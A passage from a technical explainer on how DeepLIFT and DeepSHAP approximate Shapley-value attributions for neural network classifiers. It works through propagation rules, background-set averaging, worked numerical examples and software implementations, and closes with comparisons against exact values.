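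$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

This is the summation-to-delta property. When applied to the pixels and a logit, it is the efficiency axiom with the reference image as the fully masked image.

To get from one layer to the next, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the input difference that caused it, so it acts like a slope over a finite step:

$$m_{x\to t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

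If the inputs x affect units y, which in turn affect a later unit z, the multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives:

$$m_{x_i\to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\, m_{y_j\to z}$$

Under this chain rule, the contributions of the xᵢ still add up to Δz. Multiplying each side by Δxᵢ and summing over i turns the first factors on the right into the contributions to each yⱼ, which add up to Δyⱼ. The right side is then the sum of each Δyⱼ times its multiplier, which is Δz. But the chain rule is a convention that DeepLIFT adopts, and many other ways of dividing the credit would give the same total, so the proof doesn't show whether each pixel gets the right share.

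At the end of the backward pass, each pixel's score is its multiplier times its difference from the reference. A pixel that equals the reference therefore scores zero, as it does under Shapley values with the same reference. A colour pixel has a separate score for each of its three channels, and Shrikumar and colleagues add these scores together.

The choice of reference matters as much here as for sampling. According to kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the method's own code repository, a good reference keeps the properties one doesn't care about and scrambles the others. For a CIFAR-10 network, a blurred copy of the image made the outlines of objects stand out, while a black reference gave more confusing results, possibly because the network also responded to colour.

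### The Linear and Rescale rules

The chain rule needs a multiplier for every step inside the network. Convolutions and fully connected layers, without their nonlinear functions, compute y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. The bias is the same for the image and the reference, so it cancels:

$$\Delta y = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad m_{x_i\to y} = w_i$$

DeepLIFT's Linear rule assigns each input the contribution wᵢΔxᵢ. For the linear step alone, these contributions are exact Shapley values, because each input adds the same amount in every ordering.

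The Rescale rule handles nonlinear functions of a single input, y = f(x), such as the ReLU. With only one input there is nothing to divide, so

$$m_{x\to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

When Δx is close to zero, the program uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The two rules fix both problems that gradients have. With a reference of 0, the unit ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01 has a multiplier of 0.01/10.01, so x gets a score of 0.01, which grows smoothly as x increases. In the saturated network, the total inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 1/2. The two minus signs between the inputs and y cancel, so each input gets a score of 0.5, which is also its exact Shapley value.

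*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinear function's gradient replaced by the function's average slope between the reference and the image. A programmer can therefore implement it by overriding a few gradient functions in standard software.

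Rescale is closely related to integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Integrated gradients are computed by moving all the pixels together along a straight line from the reference to the image and averaging the gradient along the way. For a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum, the two methods give identical results. For whole networks, Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially in simple models. Computing Shapley values instead means switching each pixel from its reference value to its image value in one step, so Rescale may be estimating a different quantity. In an erasure test on MNIST, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and threshold problems are not common there.

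### Starting from the logit

The backward pass starts at the logit of the class being explained, not at its softmax probability. One reason is that the softmax takes all the class logits as inputs, while the Rescale rule applies only to functions of one input.

The other reason is that probabilities cannot exceed 1, which shrinks the scores for confident predictions. Rescale does apply to a two-class classifier with one sigmoid output, and there the sigmoid's multiplier is the same for every pixel. Explaining the probability would therefore keep the heatmap's pattern but change its scale, which matters when we compare images.

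We can build the correction for pixels that raise every logit equally into the network by subtracting from each final-layer weight the mean of the corresponding weights over all classes. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the softmax output, and DeepLIFT then gives such pixels a score of zero.

### The minimum of two pixels

Rescale can still hide a pixel that matters. The function min(i1, i2), whose exact Shapley values at (5, 3) are 1.5 and 1.5, can be written as a network with one ReLU:

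| | Reference | Image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| i2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h1 = i1 − i2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 = ReLU(h1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| output = i1 − h2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The ReLU's output changes by as much as its input, so its multiplier is 1. The first pixel contributes 5 through its direct connection and −5 through h2, so its score is 0. The second pixel contributes only through h2, where two minus signs cancel, and its score is 3. Rescale's scores of (0, 3) match those from a single walk of permutation sampling in which the first pixel comes first. The opposite ordering would give the first pixel a score of 3, but it doesn't affect Rescale's result.

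Integrated gradients also give (0, 3), and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer the Shapley answer for this function. Shrikumar and colleagues call Rescale's answer misleading, because the second pixel cancels part of the first inside h2, which it could not do if the first were 0.

RevealCancel, the rule they introduced in 2017, treats the positive and negative changes inside a unit as two separate players. The Linear rule sorts each term wᵢΔxᵢ by its sign, which splits the change in the total x into Δx⁺ and Δx⁻. The nonlinear function f then receives

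$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\bigr]$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^-)-f(x^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^++\Delta x^-)-f(x^0+\Delta x^+)\bigr]$$

Each formula averages the effect of one part when it is added first and when it is added second, so Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the exact Shapley values of a two-player game. The multiplier is Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part.

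In the min network, h1 has a positive part of 5 from the first pixel and a negative part of −3 from the second. The positive part raises the ReLU's output, h2, from 0 to 5 if it is added first and from 0 to 2 if it is added second, an average change of 3.5. The negative part leaves h2 at 0 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second, an average change of −1.5. The network's output is the first pixel minus h2, so the first pixel gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and the second gets 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5, which are their exact Shapley values.

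### Two inputs with the same sign

The exact result depends on one pixel raising the ReLU's input and the other lowering it. In ReLU(a + b − 2) with a = 5, b = 1 and a reference of 0 for both, both pixels raise the input instead.

| Visible inputs | Total inside the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0 |
| a only | 3 | 3 |
| b only | −1 | 0 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

The exact Shapley values are (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 for a and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for b. Under Rescale, the total rises by 6 and the output by 4, so the multiplier is 2/3 and the scores are 3.33 for a and 0.67 for b. RevealCancel gives the same multiplier and scores because both changes go into the positive part, leaving the negative part empty.

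Both rules divide the credit in proportion to size, 5 to 1. The Shapley share of b is smaller than that because b cannot push the unit over the threshold on its own and has an effect only when a is already present. A rule that combines a and b into one change of 6 cannot reflect this.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes the two rules as the first members of a series. Rescale puts all of a unit's inputs into one group, and RevealCancel puts them into two. Each rule calculates exact Shapley values for the groups and divides each group's value linearly among its members. Using more groups brings the result closer to the inputs' exact Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. A 3 by 3 convolution over 64 channels has 576 inputs per unit, so giving each input its own group is infeasible.

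An improvement that needs less computation is to keep two groups but choose them better. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, tested a variant called RevealCancel-Mean, which splits the inputs at their mean contribution instead of at zero. In the example above, the mean is 3, so this split would separate a from b and give exactly 3.5 and 0.5. They tested the variant on a single unit with four inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 100), using 100 random sets of input values between −1,000 and 1,000. In this very small test, it came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

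Exact shares within every unit would still not make the pixel scores exact. Suppose a second unit, ReLU(u − 3), receives the first unit's output, u = 4. The second unit outputs 1 only when both pixels are present, because a alone brings u only to 3, so the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each. Its multiplier is 1/4, which would turn even the exact shares of 3.5 and 0.5 into 0.875 and 0.125. These scores are wrong because the chain rule applies one multiplier to everything passing through a unit, although the slope depends on the coalition of pixels.

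### When Rescale is the better choice

Even RevealCancel's inventors do not always prefer it. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 2) and receives a positive contribution of 5 and a negative one of −4. The total is 1, so the unit outputs 0, as it did for the reference. Rescale gives both contributions a score of 0. RevealCancel gives them 1.5 and −1.5, because the positive contribution alone would have raised the output to 3.

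Shrikumar and colleagues argue that it is better not to pass any credit through such a unit if totals below the threshold are just noise. In a network that looked for two short patterns in simulated 200-letter DNA sequences, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer gave less noisy scores than using RevealCancel throughout. They suggest this is because the convolutional units act as pattern detectors, and the input to a detector that doesn't fire may mean nothing. On MNIST, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers worsened the erasure test results.

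However, 1.5 and −1.5 are the exact Shapley values for this unit, so the noise argument is a reason to depart from Shapley values. A user who wants the best estimate of them has no reason to accept it.

In practice, the choice of rule often depends on the software. According to kundajelab, three common implementations, DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum, leave out RevealCancel, which is hard to implement by overriding gradients. For convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs, DeepSHAP and DeepExplain give the same scores as Rescale, so they should give (0, 3) for the min network.

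### Max pooling and multiplication

A max-pooling layer passes on the largest activation in each small window. ResNet-50 has one just after its first convolution, so every pixel's score must pass through it. Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that this is a problem because the largest activation usually comes from different units for the image and the reference.

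Suppose a window contains two units, with activations of 4 and 1 for the reference and 3 and 5 for the image. The maximum rises from 4 to 5, leaving a difference of 1 to divide between the units.

| Rule | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All credit to the image's maximum (2016) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights of average pooling | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

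The gradient breaks summation-to-delta. The 2016 rule preserves it here, but fails when the unit with the largest activation in the image has the same activation in the reference. If the image's activations were 0 and 1, the maximum would fall by 3, from 4 to 1, and the rule would have to assign that change to the second unit, whose activation is 1 in both the image and the reference. Koenen and Wright's package has an option to use average pooling in the backward pass.

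The 2017 paper used an MNIST network with no pooling layers and left open how best to handle max operations "beyond simply using the gradients". kundajelab reports that the broken sum has not been a noticeable problem in practice, and that DeepSHAP's code restores it by assigning the credit to the unit that is the maximum for the image or the one that is the maximum for the reference. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee had called DeepLIFT's rules "intuitive, but arbitrary" and suggested a more principled solution, deriving the rule for each component, including the max function, from its exact Shapley values. According to kundajelab, the max rule in Lundberg and Lee's later SHAP paper does not scale well.

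Units that multiply two activations, such as the gates in recurrent networks, cause a similar problem. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), for which their version of DeepLIFT violates summation-to-delta. At (3, 2) the output is 4, but their version uses the ordinary gradient for the product and gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8. The 2016 paper already contained a better rule, in which each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual activations. Here that rule gives each input 2, its exact Shapley value.

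### Two networks, one function, different scores

Shapley values depend only on the classifier's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same values. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and object that DeepLIFT lacks it. They compare two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

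The inner totals differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so the networks agree for every input. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1), which is compared with a reference of (0, 0).

In f, the outer ReLU's total rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. Rescale gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's total and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The threshold is now inside x1's own ReLU, which has a multiplier of 2/3, so Rescale gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of −1. The exact Shapley values for both functions are 1.5 and −0.5, which Rescale matches only for f.

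Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not for ratios of finite differences. However, their formula illustrating this has only a single chain of values, so the ratios cancel and the rule holds. The rule fails when a unit combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

The min network has the same problem. At (4, 4), h1 is 0 for both the image and the reference, so Rescale uses the ReLU's gradient at 0, which software normally sets to 0. The first pixel then gets all 4 and the second gets nothing. If we build the same function as i2 − ReLU(i2 − i1), the second pixel gets everything. Both results also break the symmetry axiom, which requires 2 each. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) traces DeepLIFT's lack of symmetry to its multipliers, which depend on the paths from each input to the output.

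RevealCancel gives the exact values for f, g and both min networks, but it isn't invariant either. Inserting a layer that multiplies h1 by 1 before the ReLU in the min network changes the scores at (5, 3) from (1.5, 1.5) back to (0, 3). The new layer has only one input, with a net change of 2, so the Linear rule puts all of it into the positive part and loses the separation between 5 and −3.

Real networks contain layers much like this one. A trained batch-normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another, and it often sits between a convolution and a ReLU. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives this combination as an example of why rule-based methods are not invariant. Canonization rewrites the network in a standard form before the rules are applied, for instance by merging each batch-normalisation layer into the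 neighbouring convolution. RevealCancel needs this merging step, but Rescale doesn't, because the multipliers of successive linear layers multiply together.

How much this matters depends on the use. Two training runs could in principle end with different weights that compute the same function, and a user would then see two explanations of identical behaviour. Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their extension of DeepLIFT does not guarantee invariance. They recommend it for debugging and generating hypotheses, and suggest that for high-stakes decisions it may be better to use a method that satisfies the axioms and run it to completion.

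## DeepSHAP: from one reference to an average over many

DeepLIFT scores an image against one reference, using rules chosen largely by intuition. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee proposed deriving the rules from Shapley values instead, and called the result Deep SHAP. Their version still used a single reference, the mean of the training images. The DeepSHAP in use today, which dates from 2019, repeats the backward pass for each image in a background set and averages the heatmaps.

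### The 2017 proposal

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for a whole image network, but the network consists of simple components, and many of these have exact solutions that take little computation. Suppose the last component f takes the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and earlier components compute each xⱼ from the pixels y₁, y₂ and so on. Lundberg and Lee divide each component's exact Shapley values by the differences from the expected values, written E, to get multipliers:

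$$m_{x_j\to f}=\frac{\phi_j(f,x)}{x_j-E[x_j]},\qquad m_{y_i\to x_j}=\frac{\phi_i(x_j,y)}{y_i-E[y_i]}$$

DeepLIFT's chain rule then combines the multipliers into an estimate for each pixel:

$$\phi_i(f,y)\approx\bigl(y_i-E[y_i]\bigr)\sum_j m_{y_i\to x_j}\,m_{x_j\to f}$$

In a weighted sum, pixel yᵢ contributes wᵢ(yᵢ − E[yᵢ]), so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. A ReLU has only one input, which gets the whole change in the output. If we treat every weighted sum and every ReLU as a separate component, the proposal therefore reproduces DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. It did change the treatment of max pooling. By sorting the inputs first, a program can calculate the exact Shapley values for the maximum of M inputs in about M² steps instead of M·2^M. For a 3 by 3 window, that is about 81 steps instead of 4,608.

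The mean image is a poor reference for a nonlinear network because the formulas require the expected activation of every hidden unit, which can differ from the unit's activation on the mean image. Suppose a ReLU receives a weighted sum of pixels that equals −1 for half the training images and 1 for the other half. Its average output is 0.5, but on the mean image its input is 0 and so is its output. Much as with a black reference, regions that resemble the mean image also get too little credit, as Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey.

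### One heatmap for each reference

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, treated the mean reference as a flaw in the original method. Their version takes K background images r₁ to r_K, usually a random sample of the training data, and computes a full set of DeepLIFT scores against each one. The estimate for pixel i of the image x is the average score:

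$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_i(r_k)\,\bigl(x_i-r_{k,i}\bigr)$$

Here m_i(r_k) is the multiplier from pixel i to the logit when r_k is the reference. Each reference needs its own multipliers, because a ReLU's average slope depends on the input it receives at the reference.

DeepLIFT's inventors had already suggested averaging over several references as a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues proved that averaging is correct, provided that the values for each single reference are exact Shapley values. Let D be the background set and let v_r(S) be the score when the pixels in S come from x and all the others come from r. The value function for the whole set is the average of these scores:

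$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in D}v_r(S)$$

Putting this into the ordering formula for the Shapley value gives

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i(v)&=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in D}\Bigl(v_r(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v_r(P_i^\pi)\Bigr)\\&=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in D}\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl(v_r(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v_r(P_i^\pi)\Bigr)\\&=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in D}\phi_i(v_r)\end{aligned}$$

The proof only requires swapping the order of two finite sums, and the result also follows from the linearity axiom. The values add up to the image's score minus the average score of the background images.

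The proof relies on v taking all the masked pixels from one background image at a time and giving every background image the same weight, whichever pixels are visible. Chen and colleagues start from the expected output given the visible pixels, then replace the conditioning with an intervention, which sets the visible pixels to their values in x without changing the distribution of the others. Under the conditional distribution, background images that match the visible pixels would get more weight, and these weights would change each time another pixel became visible, so the sums would no longer separate. DeepSHAP therefore estimates Shapley values for spliced images rather than the conditional values in Lundberg and Lee's original definition.

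The background set also determines what the image is compared with. In their 2021 revision of the method, Chen and colleagues explained a network's estimate of a 74-year-old man's mortality risk. His age and sex had a large effect when the background set was the general population. With other older men as the background, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Similarly, a background set of handwritten 3s would show what makes a digit an 8 rather than a 3.

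### Dark pixels in CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues first demonstrated the new version on a small convolutional network that classified 75.56% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They explained the network's output for three pictures of dark objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. The dark pixels that formed the objects received very little credit with a black reference, but a large share with 1,000 random training images as references.

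Dark pixels get low scores because they hardly differ from a black reference. Chen and colleagues found the same bias when they used integrated gradients or Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, so it comes from the reference and not from DeepLIFT's chain rule. This is a good argument against a black reference, but we learn little from it about how close the new scores were to exact Shapley values, because the main evidence for them was that the heatmaps looked more sensible.

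With a background set, an empty region can also receive credit, which is impossible with a blank reference. In a test on MNIST with 100 random images as references, the blank centre of a 0 received credit for the classification.

### An error that shrinks and an error that stays

The theorem applies to exact Shapley values, but DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores. Let s_i(r) be DeepLIFT's score for pixel i with reference r, and φ_i(r) the exact Shapley value for the same reference. If we draw K references at random from a larger population of images, the error of the estimate has two parts:

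$$\hat\phi_i-\phi_i=\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_i(r_k)-E[s_i(r)]}_{\text{finite background set}}+\underbrace{E\bigl[s_i(r)-\phi_i(r)\bigr]}_{\text{DeepLIFT's own error}}$$

The first part averages to zero over repeated draws, and its typical size is τ/√K, where τ is the standard deviation of the pixel's score across references. The second part does not depend on K. It comes from the chain rule and the rules for single units, and it disappears only if DeepLIFT's errors for different references happen to cancel.

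The function min(i1, i2) shows both parts. The input is again (5, 3), and half the background images are (0, 0) and half are (6, 6). With (6, 6) as the reference, the score is 6 when both pixels are masked, 5 when only the first is visible, 3 when only the second is visible and 3 when both are visible. The first pixel's marginal contributions are −1 and 0, and the second pixel's are −3 and −2. Averaging these gives exact Shapley values of −0.5 and −2.5. The table compares them with Rescale's scores for the ReLU version of the function, i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2).

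| Reference | Exact Shapley values | DeepLIFT with Rescale |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 3) |
| (6, 6) | (−0.5, −2.5) | (0, −3) |
| Average over both | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Mean reference, (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The correct values for this background set are (0.5, −0.5), but DeepSHAP gives (0, 0). RevealCancel would give the exact values for both references and therefore the correct average, so the error comes from Rescale, not the averaging.

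The mean reference produces (0, 0) for a different reason. The second pixel already has its reference value of 3, and the minimum stays at 3 whether the first pixel is 3 or 5. Even exact Shapley values are zero here, because the input is compared with the mean of the two background images rather than with each image separately.

If we draw the references at random, the second pixel's score is 3 or −3 each time, so its standard error is 3/√K. With 36 references this is 0.5, as large as the permanent error. Beyond that, the permanent error is the larger of the two, and adding references doesn't reduce it. The first pixel's error is harder to notice because the pixel scores 0 with either reference. Every background set gives the same estimate, so repeated runs agree perfectly, although the exact value is 0.5.

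The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues classifies DeepSHAP as biased but free of variance. It has no variance when the background set is fixed, because the calculation involves no randomness, but drawing a new set changes the heatmap.

### How many references to use

Each reference takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, we can express the computation in model runs:

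| Background set | Equivalent model runs | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 300 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1,000 images | 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| All 60,000 MNIST training digits | 180,000 | 3 minutes |
| All 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs | 3.8 million | about an hour |

Some software reruns the image being explained for every reference, which doubles these figures. Even so, using 1,000 references takes far less computation than evaluating a single random ordering of a photograph's 50,176 pixels.

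This advantage shrinks when the players are patches. DeepSHAP takes just as long, because it still has to score every pixel, while permutation sampling could use the same 3,000 runs for about 15 orderings of 196 patches. Chen and colleagues score a patch by adding up the scores of its pixels. Even if the pixel scores were exact Shapley values, this sum would generally differ from the Shapley value of the patch as a single player, as it did in the four-pixel example.

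DeepSHAP's computation also grows with the number of classes explained, because it needs a separate backward pass for each class and reference. A sampling method can explain every class from the same runs, since each run on a masked image gives the scores of all the classes. SHAP's implementation of DeepSHAP, DeepExplainer, has an option to explain only the highest-scoring classes.

According to SHAP's documentation, 100 random references give a good estimate of the expected values and 1,000 a very good one, while using the whole training set would take too much computation. The variance of the estimate shrinks as 1/N for N references, so going from 100 to 1,000 should divide the variance by 10 and the typical error by about 3. The documentation gives the variance as roughly 1/√N, but that is the rate for the standard error.

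Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this with DeepExplainer on a small network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 background sets of each size and used every set to explain the same 13,476 hospital admissions. Increasing the set size from 100 to 1,000 patients reduced the variance of the attributions' absolute values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. The median factor was 13, not far from the expected 10.

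The rankings of the variables were less stable than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues added up each variable's absolute values over all the admissions, ranked the variables and divided each ranking into quarters. They then compared the rankings from different background sets of the same size:

| References | Overlap between matching quarters | Score for adjacent variables in the same order |
|---|---|---|
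| 100 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Both measures have a maximum of 1. The order score takes a fourth root, which raises it, so even with 1,000 references at most 64% of adjacent pairs matched on average. The variables at the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than those in the middle. A heatmap for one image should be even less stable, because it ranks thousands of pixels and has no average over 13,476 cases to smooth out the noise.

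The study used hospital data and only one network, so we cannot use its figures to determine how many references a photograph needs. A user can estimate each pixel's standard error by saving a separate heatmap for each reference and comparing them, as with batches of random orderings. Yuan and colleagues recommend timing a trial with about 100 references, then using as large a background set as computing time allows. This is sensible for reducing the first kind of error, but neither the trial nor the standard error provides any information about the second kind.

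In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend drawing a large set of references uniformly at random, which keeps the background average unbiased. For a small set, they suggest k-means clustering to cover the data better. But if the references are the cluster centres, each is an average of several images, which brings back some of the problems of the mean image. In the min example, a single cluster containing (0, 0) and (6, 6) has its centre at (3, 3).

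### Exact for linear networks

DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values if every layer of the network is linear. Chen and colleagues show this by following the paths from a pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, multiplied by the pixel's difference from the reference, and the pixel's score is the sum over all its paths. This sum equals the pixel's marginal contribution in every ordering, as with a single linear step, so it is the pixel's Shapley value.

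A network with ReLUs is also a single linear function over the masked images for all references if each ReLU stays on or stays off across all of them. DeepSHAP is then exact. This is unlikely for a deep network when the references are ordinary photographs, because these differ greatly from the explained image.

DeepSHAP is also exact when the output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one pixel, even if the terms are nonlinear. Suppose the output is x², the pixel is 2 and the two references are 0 and 2. The exact values are 4 and 0, which average to 2, and Rescale gives the same results. Using only the mean reference, 1, would give 3, so averaging over the background set corrects an error in this case.

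### Why the right total proves so little

DeepSHAP's scores, like DeepLIFT's, add up to the right total as long as each component's shares do. Chen and colleagues proved that this holds at every layer, not just at the pixels, even if parts of the model are decision trees instead of neural networks.

Their proof uses only the sum of each component's shares, so it would also hold for a rule that gave all of a unit's credit to its first input with a nonzero difference. In the min example, Rescale's scores for the reference (0, 0) add up to 3, and its averaged scores add up to 0. Both totals are correct, even though the individual scores are wrong.

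The total is still useful for finding software faults. By default, DeepExplainer checks additivity by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for the background set. *Tutorial A3* from tangermeme, a library for networks that analyse DNA sequences, shows what such a check can detect. tangermeme's DeepSHAP code is based on that of Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch.

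With 20 references, the gaps between the two totals were about a millionth or less on a CPU and at most 0.0005 on a GPU, which is consistent with rounding error. The tutorial then switches off the Rescale rule for ReLUs, so that the program uses their ordinary gradients, and the gaps grow to between 1.8 and 12.1. Any unrecognised nonlinear layer can cause the same fault, because tangermeme treats unknown layers as linear. Dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, can also cause gaps if it is left on while the scores are computed.

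The acceptable gap depends on the size of the output. According to tangermeme's tutorial, a gap of 0.0001 is harmless when the predictions are above 0.1, but a gap of 0.00001 is a problem when the predictions are equally small. The check cannot show whether the background set is large enough. Both totals use the same references, so a set of three can pass as easily as a set of a thousand.

### What current software computes

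Most users get the Rescale rule. As of June 2026, Captum's source code applies it to every supported operation with a single varying input, including sigmoids and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers. Earlier approaches that intercepted whole layers could miss operations written as plain function calls, so Captum now has separate rules for many such calls.

For operations with two varying inputs, such as multiplication, division and the minimum of two numbers, Captum averages each input's effect over the two possible orders. According to the code's comments, DeepExplainer divides credit the same way. The result is the exact Shapley value for that one operation. In the min example, DeepSHAP's attributions depend on how the programmer writes the function, even though the output is the same. With PyTorch's built-in minimum, the rule gives the exact values, (1.5,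 1.5) for the reference (0, 0) and (−0.5, −2.5) for (6, 6), which average to (0.5, −0.5). With a ReLU, Rescale gives (0, 3) and (0, −3), which average to (0, 0).

Both libraries get the total right for max pooling without the exact solution from the 2017 proposal. In Captum's code, if the maximum is higher for the image than for the reference, the unit with the largest activation in the image gets the whole increase. If the maximum is lower, the unit with the largest activation in the reference gets the whole decrease. The chosen unit's activation always differs between the image and the reference, so the program can divide by the difference to get a multiplier. This fixes the failure of DeepLIFT's 2016 rule, but the shares can still be wrong. In the earlier max-pooling example, where the maximum rises from 4 to 5, both rules give the same inexact scores.

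SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* uses a network with two max-pooling layers and a final softmax. Its heatmaps therefore explain probabilities, so someone who adapts the example to another classifier should usually remove the softmax.

Batch normalisation causes no difficulty for Rescale as long as the network is in evaluation mode. SHAP's documentation warns against computing the scores in training mode, which changes how batch normalisation and dropout behave. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, is harder to handle because it divides the activations by their own standard deviation, so its scale changes as pixels appear. Captum has rules for the squares, reciprocal square roots and products involved, so the scores can still add up to the right total if the layer is written out in these steps, but each step's multiplier is based only on the reference and the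 full image.

Attention layers are the other main part of a transformer. They compare a query from one patch with keys from the other patches, turn the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and use the weights to average the patches' values. Captum breaks the softmax into a subtraction, exponentials, a sum and a division, and applies a rule to each nonlinear step. For matrix multiplication, it uses the same averaging as DeepLIFT's 2016 rule for products. This is exact for a single multiplication, but attention chains several.

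A simplified attention layer without the softmax shows the effect. Suppose the output is the product of a query, a key and a value, all equal to 1 in the image and 0 in the reference. The output is 1 only when all three are present, so each has an exact Shapley value of 1/3. Ordinary gradients would give each of them 1, for a total of 3, and an additivity check would fail. Captum's rule first splits the credit equally between the value and the query-key product, then splits the product's half equally between the query and the key. The value gets 1/2 and the query and key get 1/4 each, so the total is 1 and the check passes.

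## Measured error against exact or near-exact Shapley values

The credits in the simplified attention layer add up to the right total, although each of them is wrong. To measure such errors, we need trusted Shapley values to compare the estimates with. We can get these by scoring every coalition, which is feasible for about 20 players, or by sampling for much longer than anyone would in practice. Both methods take so much computation that few studies have used either for image classifiers.

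### The 2019 comparison

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) compared backward-pass methods directly with sampling. They tested DeepLIFT with its Rescale and RevealCancel rules, integrated gradients, permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and their new method, DASP. They also tested occlusion, which masks one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. All the methods used a reference of zeros.

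They measured accuracy in two ways. The root mean squared error is the typical distance between an estimate and the trusted value. The Spearman rank correlation shows how well two rankings of the features agree, with 1 for identical rankings. Ancona and colleagues plotted both against the number of model runs in three tests:

| Task | Players | Inputs explained | Trusted values |
|---|---|---|---|
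| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 measurements | 100 | exact, from 262,144 runs per input |
| Patterns in DNA sequences | 200 letters | 50 | about 800,000 sampling iterations per input |
| MNIST digits | 784 pixels | 50 | sampling, 6 million runs in about 4 hours |

The digit classifier was LeNet-5, a small design from 1998 with two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and three fully connected layers.

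The wording is unclear about whether the 6 million runs were for each digit or for all 50 together. They were probably for each digit, which would be about 7,700 orderings per digit. If one iteration is one model run, the DNA test took 40 million runs in 45 minutes, or about 15,000 a second. Six million runs per digit would mean about 21,000 a second, which is much closer to that speed than the roughly 400 a second that 6 million in total would mean.

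In all three tests, DASP came closer to the exact or near-exact Shapley values than the backward-pass methods and occlusion. Sampling became more accurate than DASP only after many more runs. The paper's main text plots the errors without giving their values, so the plots show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps between them. Ancona and colleagues conclude that backward-pass methods are fast but coarse approximations of Shapley values.

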